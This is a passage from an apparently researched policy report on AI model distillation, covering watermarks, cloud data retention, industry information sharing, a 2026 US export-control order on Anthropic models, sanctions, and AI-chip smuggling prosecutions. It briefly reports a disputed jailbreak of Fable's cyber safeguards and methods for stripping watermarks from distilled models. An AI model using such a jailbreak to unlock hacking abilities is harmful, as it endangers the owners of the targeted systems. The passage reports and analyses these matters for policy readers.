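A higher $\lambda$ does more harm to the student, but it also makes the teacher choose less likely tokens and eventually make more mistakes. If the provider applies the method to everyone, all its customers bear any loss of quality and the cost of the extra computing. If it applies the method only to suspects, it again needs a reliable way to find them. The experiments used small models, and it is not clear how well the method would work against a developer that filters its data carefully and then does a great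 deal of reinforcement learning.

### Watermarks

A watermark may let the provider prove afterwards that distillation happened, but it doesn't prevent it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme that uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, with a new division at each step. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this preference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

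If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text should contain about 50 percent green tokens. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the total number of tokens counted, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose a student model writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 of them are green. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $z$ is $200/50 = 4$. If the tokens were independent, a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 texts. The student learned the teacher's slight preference for green tokens from the training text, without access to the key.

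Sander and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text carries detectable traces of the watermark. When they could examine the student's parameters, they detected these traces even if only 5 percent of its training text was watermarked. The probability of getting such a result by chance was less than one in 100,000. Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so an American provider could run this kind of test on those models.

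Watermarks can have little effect on honest users. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Google DeepMind researchers reported a trial of their SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. The trial did not test whether the watermark would survive in a student model trained on those responses.

A determined distiller can probably remove the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) tested methods that clean the training text before distillation and methods that clean the student model afterwards. One method of each kind removed the inherited watermark completely, and the one applied to the student did so with little loss of what the student had learned. A watermark is therefore most likely to catch developers who don't suspect it is there or don't bother to clean their data.

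Finding a watermark in a student model shows that its training data included watermarked text, but not who collected that text, because the developer could have downloaded it from a public dataset. But a published watermark test would let outsiders check at least part of an accusation, which they can't do with Anthropic's account records. No American provider seems to have announced finding its watermark in a Chinese company's model.

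These changes to the text do little to stop a developer from using Claude to grade its own model's answers. If the developer asks only whether an answer is right or wrong, Claude's reply is a single word, which is too short to hold a watermark, and the provider can spoil it only by having Claude give the wrong grade.

### Cloud contracts

Anthropic can compare accounts only if it can see their traffic. It said in February that the proxy networks spread their requests across its own API and other companies' clouds. Anthropic often can't see the prompts sent through those clouds because of the contracts that govern them. CNAS quotes Amazon Web Services (AWS) as guaranteeing that customers' inputs and the model's outputs "are not shared with any model providers". A hospital or bank may choose AWS's Bedrock service because of that guarantee.

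An April 2026 version of AWS's rules allowed it to send model developers anonymised figures from its own classifiers, but no prompts (AWS). Anthropic could learn from such figures that suspicious requests were rising on Bedrock, but couldn't use them to match a Bedrock account with one on its own API.

For every model before Fable 5, Bedrock customers' prompts and answers had stayed with AWS. Anthropic tried to change this with Fable 5 by requiring customers to let AWS send it that data, which it would keep for 30 days and could have people review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

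AWS has since dropped the arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* says the company now keeps the prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 itself, for up to 30 days, and does not share them with Anthropic. Automated classifiers search all of this traffic for abuse, and AWS staff may review flagged traffic (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). Some large customers are exempt from the retention until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

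Keeping the data matters because a distillation campaign may become obvious only after several weeks. A classifier that checks each request on arrival can't compare it with earlier requests unless those were stored. But the new rule covers only the newest Claude models. AWS doesn't retain prompts for Opus 4.8 whatever settings the customer chooses, and distillers have used Opus models heavily.

AWS now has the evidence for Fable, but it has less reason than Anthropic to look for distillation. CNAS notes that the big cloud companies profit from offering many models and don't depend on any one model staying ahead. These companies even sell open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

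### Sharing information between companies

A distiller can query GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time, and each company sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. The companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share and wanted clearer government guidance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*.

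Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from working together against customers or other rivals. Companies that exchange the network addresses of suspected fraudsters have a good argument that this is harmless, but an agreement to refuse the same customers or delay releasing models looks much more like a cartel. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing detection, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this as evidence that American companies are not working together to stop distillation, although it acknowledges that the Forum has organised some sharing.

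Sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks once raised similar antitrust worries. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote antitrust protection into law the following year. It is unclear whether that protection applies to distillation, because a distiller usually logs in and asks questions instead of breaking in. A bill introduced in July 2026 would cover distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when it poses a significant threat to national security. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' institute helped the sponsors with it.

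Even with an antitrust exemption, providers would still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that restricts when they may disclose customers' messages and records. The Act allows disclosure to protect a provider's own "rights or property", but CNAS says it is unsettled whether that covers regular sharing across the industry.

CNAS proposes that companies share hashes instead of prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to discover that they have received the same text without showing each other the text itself. Technology companies already use a shared database of hashes to find terrorist images and videos. Distillers' prompts are harder to match because they tend to be variations rather than exact copies, as in Anthropic's example of the data analyst. The companies would need codes that also match similar texts,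 and such codes reveal more about what customers wrote.

Gaps in membership also limit the Forum. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-up. CNAS wants it to admit OpenRouter and similar services for work on distillation, because these services know which customers sent the requests they forward. Their business depends on American models, so the models' developers have some power to make them cooperate.

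The government also has information that companies lack, such as who is behind a transfer station. Security Management reported that the White House promised in April to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and to help them coordinate. The September advisory made some of that information public and urged model developers, cloud companies and routing services to compare what they see. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

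## US legal controls on access to AI models

Companies such as Anthropic usually decide whom to keep out of their models, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier, and Mythos 5, the less restricted model on which Fable 5 is based. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The order lasted only 18 days, but the dispute over whether it was lawful also affects what the government can do about resellers and distillers.

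### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including some of the company's own employees. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Before this order, it had never used one to exclude all foreign nationals.

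The order could reach people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which covers any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a French colleague there, the law treats this as an export to France. Permanent residents (green card holders) don't count as foreign.

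Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its usual checks were little help. An IP address in Ohio might belong to a student from Brazil. Its photo-ID check accepted driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship, and a Brazilian passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. When another company builds Claude into an app, Anthropic may not know who the app's users are.

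Nationality was also a poor test for preventing diversion. Under the definition Harvard Law Review describes, a company incorporated outside the United States is foreign. The order therefore excluded a British hospital but would have treated a Delaware shell company with a hidden Chinese owner as American, though not the company's foreign staff.

Giving access only to named users is much easier than excluding prohibited ones. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. In late June the government took a similar approach and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A provider can check 100 organisations by hand, but not all the users of a product like Fable, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of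 people. Even with a list of approved organisations, the provider has to trust each one to control its own staff.

### The government's reason, and its critics

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the safeguards that limit Fable's hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he claimed that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

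Anthropic gave a much milder description, saying the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Even if Sacks was right, a nationality rule was a strange remedy, because the same jailbreak would have worked for an American criminal.

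The legal grounds did not fit well either. According to Harvard Law Review, the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to every foreign national. The rule also covers the risk of diversion to such uses, according to HEAL Security. That might justify a wider order, since someone in Britain could pass access on to someone in Russia, but an American could do the same.

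Some critics thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had wanted its Pentagon contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon later declared the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

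Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the administration was targeting Anthropic or held extreme views on national security. He noted that the same administration wanted to export advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

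*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June, OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials' worries about powerful models were not just a pretext for attacking Anthropic, although the government only made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order.

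### How the order ended

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Sobhan describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Bove reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

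None of these published commitments requires Anthropic to determine its users' nationality. The order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, but the settlement dealt with the model's safeguards and the company's cooperation.

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as writing that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, including through deemed exports. The wording implies that Anthropic had needed a licence until then, so the department did not concede that it had overstepped its powers.

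### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Ten days before the order, CNAS wrote that the department did not treat answers sent through an API as controlled items. The order seems to contradict this. Rozenshtein helps explain the conflict by distinguishing between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But Fable's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of those employees might be needed to fix a jailbreak.

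An output could also be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use something on the control list, such as certain hacking tools. This could cover some of Fable's answers, but is unlikely to cover a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

Legal support is weakest for controls on access. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In 2016 it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code.

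Harvard Law Review questions the argument, which the department might make, that distillation makes access as good as a release. It compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. If anything, the comparison overstates the department's case, because distillation doesn't recover the teacher's parameters but produces a different model with some of the same abilities.

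CNAS's description of the general rule can be right despite the June order, which created a special licence requirement for one company and two models but did not change the regulations for everyone else. The department has since withdrawn it. The startup Legion LegalTech sued the government in late June, alleging that the order was unlawful (Lawfare), but no court seems to have decided whether access to a model is an export. The department has claimed the power to make such exceptions but has not had to defend it to a final judgment.

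### Why listing a reseller may not cut it off

If the Commerce Department put the operator of a transfer station on the Entity List, Anthropic would not need a licence to keep answering the operator's requests, provided Claude's answers are not controlled items. CNAS says a listing would still hurt the operator's reputation and oblige American companies to check for its name.

The department could instead send Anthropic an "is informed" letter about that operator. This would be closer to its normal practice than the June order was, because it would name a particular customer. But it would depend on the same disputed idea that answering a prompt is an export.

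The gap makes little difference to Anthropic, because its terms already forbid it to serve the operator and its main problem is finding the accounts. It matters more for companies with less reason to turn customers away, such as a cloud company that sells many developers' models or a routing service that is paid for every request.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is meant to close this gap. CNAS says the act would give the department explicit authority over remote access to controlled items, including through APIs. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote as a sign that existing law didn't clearly provide that authority.

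Even if the Act became law, the department would probably have to decide which models count as controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. CNAS was still urging Congress to pass the Act in June 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since. The department's November rule on data centres concerns the use of chips, so it doesn't establish whether a Chinese customer may send prompts to Claude.

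### Bills against distillation

Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), deals with distillation directly. The State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would have to formally decide whether each of them belonged on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. PBS reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April, the same week that the White House published its memo on distillation.

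Critics object that the bill's definition of distillation depends heavily on whether someone broke a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite whenever they like. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises doubts and may hinder innovation"; Sun Media, Taiwan, 2026) reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. CNAS notes that the bill applies only to entities linked to a country of concern, so an American professor who broke Anthropic's terms would not be put on the list.

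Sun Media warns that the bill asks for too little evidence and that officials might rely on AI companies' own accusations. This objection is harder to answer than the first. Anthropic has not published the records behind its counts, and the security agencies' September advisory contained impossible dates. A company listed publicly on such evidence would have trouble defending itself. Critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, which would also let outsiders check claims they now have to take on trust.

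A milder bipartisan bill followed in October. It would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for the earlier bill's passage.

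Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won control of both its chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter export controls into the year-end defence bill, but supporters of the push are mainly concerned about chips.

### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and restrict dealings with the people responsible, without waiting for Congress. CNAS wants an IEEPA order that would forbid American companies to provide AI services to named distillers and resellers. Unlike an Entity List entry, the order would apply to the service itself, so nobody would have to show that a model's answer was an export.

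CNAS proposes starting with a ban on providing AI services to Chinese developers and a full freeze on the assets of the intermediaries they use. If the developers kept distilling, the government would freeze their assets too. The freeze would extend to subsidiaries under the Treasury's 50 percent rule.

Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, which sets a precedent for restricting access to AI models. But Congress has barred the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to control "informational materials", an exception meant to protect the free exchange of ideas. According to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answers arguably qualify. A ban on serving a few named companies might survive a challenge based on this exception more easily than a ban on serving all foreigners, though this too is untested.

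In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to ICT Business' *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat*. China's commerce ministry promised to defend the country's interests. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu asked why the administration was threatening Chinese AI companies while allowing sales of powerful chips to China, IIPLA reported. The president does not appear to have issued an emergency order on distillation since then.

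The US government imposed sanctions over stolen AI technology on 19 October, but they had nothing to do with distillation. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), they targeted five companies and investment funds connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which it had first applied in February against a Russian and two companies (King & Spalding). The sanctions freeze the targets' property and ban nearly all transactions with them, according to the listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

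That Act covers theft of trade secrets, so it would be difficult to use against most distillation. A provider sells its model's answers to anyone who meets its terms, so it is hard to call those answers secret. Hidden reasoning traces might qualify more easily, because the provider takes steps to conceal them.

The next day, the Chinese commerce ministry objected mainly to an order that US federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also condemned the trade-secret sanctions, which ABC News put in its headline, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The protest is easy to misread as a response to sanctions over distillation. Neither the order nor the trade-secret sanctions stop a Chinese company from using an American model.

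### The listing that did not happen

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, cites a June 2026 Reuters report that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List the previous year, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration held the listings back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling on the government to list the Chinese developers accused of distillation.

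Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to buy American chips and other controlled goods, although its unlisted subsidiaries could have escaped the licence requirement while the Affiliates Rule was suspended. It would not necessarily have cut off DeepSeek's access to Claude, because of the gap in controls on API access. Nor would it have proved that DeepSeek had distilled American models, since US officials also accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

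### Fraud and computer-misuse law

Prosecutors can use existing laws against people who steal or sell accounts. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication) and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Handling the payments could be money laundering. Microsoft used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in its civil case against Storm-2139, which allegedly used other customers' keys.

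A distiller who pays for an account is a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer don't break the computer-misuse law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A student who distils Claude through an honestly opened account has probably broken only a contract. If a company lied about its identity to get the account, prosecutors could argue that it never had permission. According to Sun Media, the White House concluded in an April memo that the computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are inadequate against large-scale distillation.

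### Whether any of this would work

In November, Feldman and colleagues argued that the US government has the tools to act against resellers. Resellers are easy to find. CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude's API had made over 50,000 sales, and that the relay company CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

CNAS recommends criminal investigations with the help of governments in places where the stations operate. Singapore might cooperate, but Hong Kong, the other main hub that CNAS identifies, probably would not. CNAS also recommends that the Treasury warn banks about the stations' payments. It suggests that providers look for servers, staff and payment channels shared with a listed company, to catch operators who reopen under a new name.

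In July, Uren (2026) was much more pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. He expected the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban, because its paying customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as distillers. He thought the June order had probably prevented distillation, but only by stopping everyone from using the models. This overstates the order's effect, because distillers could still use Anthropic's Opus models.

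Prices support Uren's view of the retail trade. According to a headline in October, American AI was still selling in China for about a tenth of its official price after months of pressure from both governments. A reseller put on a sanctions list can trade under another name.

Uren thought punishing particular AI developers was more promising. Alibaba can't disappear and reopen under a new name, and Anthropic pointed out to senators that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Just Security likewise argues that technical defences alone will not deter Chinese developers, and recommends combining the Entity List with new sanctions. But Uren doubted that the administration would risk its relations with Beijing, and the delay in listing DeepSeek supports his doubt. Alibaba is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits its business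 with the US military. Nobody knows whether freezing Alibaba's assets would make it stop distilling, because the government has not tried it.

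## Smuggled AI chips and the Megaspeed case

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List over AI chips, not distillation. It added Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power, and five of its related companies at the same time. US officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed sent restricted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies.

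### Moving a chip or renting one

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Exporters need a US licence to send the most advanced ones to China. They also need one to sell them to Chinese companies abroad, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Because Apex's ultimate parent is Alibaba, Apex could not buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips and install them in Singapore without a licence.

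One way around the restriction is physical diversion. A company in Malaysia orders servers, tells the seller it will use them there, and ships them on to China. Traders have sent Western electronics to Russia in much the same way.

The other way is to rent the chips. The servers stay in Malaysia and engineers in Hangzhou use them over the internet, so the Chinese company gets the computing power without any chip entering China. Until November 2026, US controls dealt mainly with where the hardware went and who received it, and many American lawmakers regarded rental as a loophole.

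### From first suspicion to the Entity List

The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

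The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The article found no reports of charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November.

Commerce filed the Entity List additions on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Commerce said in its statement that the investigation began in 2024 but didn't give the month, so the listing came 23 to 35 months later.

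A lack of proof does not explain the delay well, because Commerce didn't need proof. The notice, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but doesn't say that any diversion took place. Secrecy isn't a very good explanation either, since Megaspeed already knew from the inspection that it was under suspicion.

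Politics probably played a part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce, saying that other departments had pushed for a listing and "Commerce had the pen". ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and suggested that he had held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The pressure rose sharply in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over affairs, including one with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, hours before Commerce posted the listing.

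Megaspeed says that it complies with all applicable US and local laws, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has opened an internal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigators had earlier looked into Alice Huang and found no grounds to go further, because the chips had only passed through the country (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

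### What the listing changes

Nvidia's refusal to sell bound only Nvidia, so a server maker or a dealer in used equipment could still supply Megaspeed if no other restriction applied. The listing applies to every exporter, and officials will normally refuse a licence.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing covered AI chips. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and the notice left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. The bureau rejected this reading. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), a Commerce official explains that other regulations already give the department authority over advanced chips made abroad.

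Commerce had to name Megaspeed's parent and subsidiaries individually because its Affiliates Rule is still suspended. Even if the rule returns in January, listing Apex will not affect Alibaba itself, because the restrictions extend to companies that a listed company owns but not to its owner.

### What Alibaba was paying for

*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) describes corporate records that connect Apex to Megaspeed. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged computer equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under a contract.

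Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) summarises reporting by Reuters and Bloomberg on the sums involved. A source told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found records of a prepayment to Megaspeed of up to $474 million. It also estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed had acquired about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites unnamed reports that Alice Huang helped to broker deals worth $12 billion, but those deals may include equipment that never arrived.

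These look like rental payments. A customer that pays hundreds of millions of dollars before the servers are running will want a claim on them in case the supplier fails. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba. If so, many of the chips were probably in Southeast Asian data centres, where Megaspeed had said they would be.

Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. That could be true even if Apex rented all of Megaspeed's servers, because renting a chip doesn't require moving it. It could also be true even if Megaspeed sent other chips to China. The inspectors who visited in June 2025 could have compared the equipment they found with Nvidia's sales records, but neither department has published the results.

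### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A week before the listing, Commerce released its rule on rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Under the rule's text, the location of the data centre doesn't matter, although Johnson's article describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

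Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760\text{ H100 chips}$$

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of about the same processing power, so a cluster a little over a third of that size would cross the threshold. The rule adds linked data centres together, so an operator who split the chips among several sites could stay below the threshold only if the sites weren't linked. That would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would be less of a problem for answering customers' questions, which a company can do with many independent copies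 of a model.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. Officials will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

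The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Commerce can add other countries to the list, and threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

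Data centres and chip sellers must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in China indirectly owns or controls them. They will have the same difficulty as Anthropic in identifying the real owner of a Singapore company whose shares are in a nominee's name. In November, Alibaba forecast that the limits on rental would temporarily slow the growth of its AI revenue in 2027, and said it was counting on its own chips to soften the long-term effect.

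### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist relied largely on press reports about smuggling networks and sellers in China, and had to allow for what reporters had missed. The top of the range is tens of times the bottom, so the median is a rough guide at best.

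In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. That pace would come to $4 billion a year. By comparison, 140,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $4.2 billion. The two totals are close, but they cover different years and different chips, so the agreement may be luck. Jensen Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, a position that is hard to maintain after later prosecutions.

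The same newspaper found that a rack of eight B200 chips, then among Nvidia's newest, sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000), about 50 percent above the usual American price. Resold access to Claude, by contrast, sells at a steep discount. A smuggler normally has to buy chips from someone who paid Nvidia for them, whereas transfer stations have much cheaper sources of supply. The premium suggests that export controls make chips scarcer in China, even if smuggled chips still get in.

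### The main prosecutions

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement. The table shows four of the main American cases, with the quantities prosecutors gave.

| Case | Announced | Goods | Route or method | Result when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged |
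| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten computers containing H100s intercepted | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, exported or nearly exported | False labels and shipping papers | Owner and company had pleaded guilty; two other people charged |
| Supermicro servers, New York | March 2026 | Servers worth at least $510 million | A buyer in Southeast Asia | Three people charged |

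The New York defendants include a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, though prosecutors did not charge the company. They allege that the Southeast Asian buyer acquired about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The joint statement's "billions of dollars' worth" of chips probably includes the whole $2.5 billion, although prosecutors had traced only part of it to China.

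The Texas and New York cases together involve about $670 million of goods, roughly a sixth of what 140,000 chips would cost at $30,000 each. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the median estimate is too high. It isn't possible to tell which from the prosecutions, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

### How investigators found them

A chip is easier to trace than a model's answer. It has a serial number and a location, and its maker keeps sales records that investigators can ask for. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving a few hundred servers takes trucks, aircraft and customs declarations. If a data centre in Malaysia sends its servers to China, an inspector can see that they are gone. Anthropic has records too, but anyone who receives an answer from Claude can copy it without Anthropic noticing.

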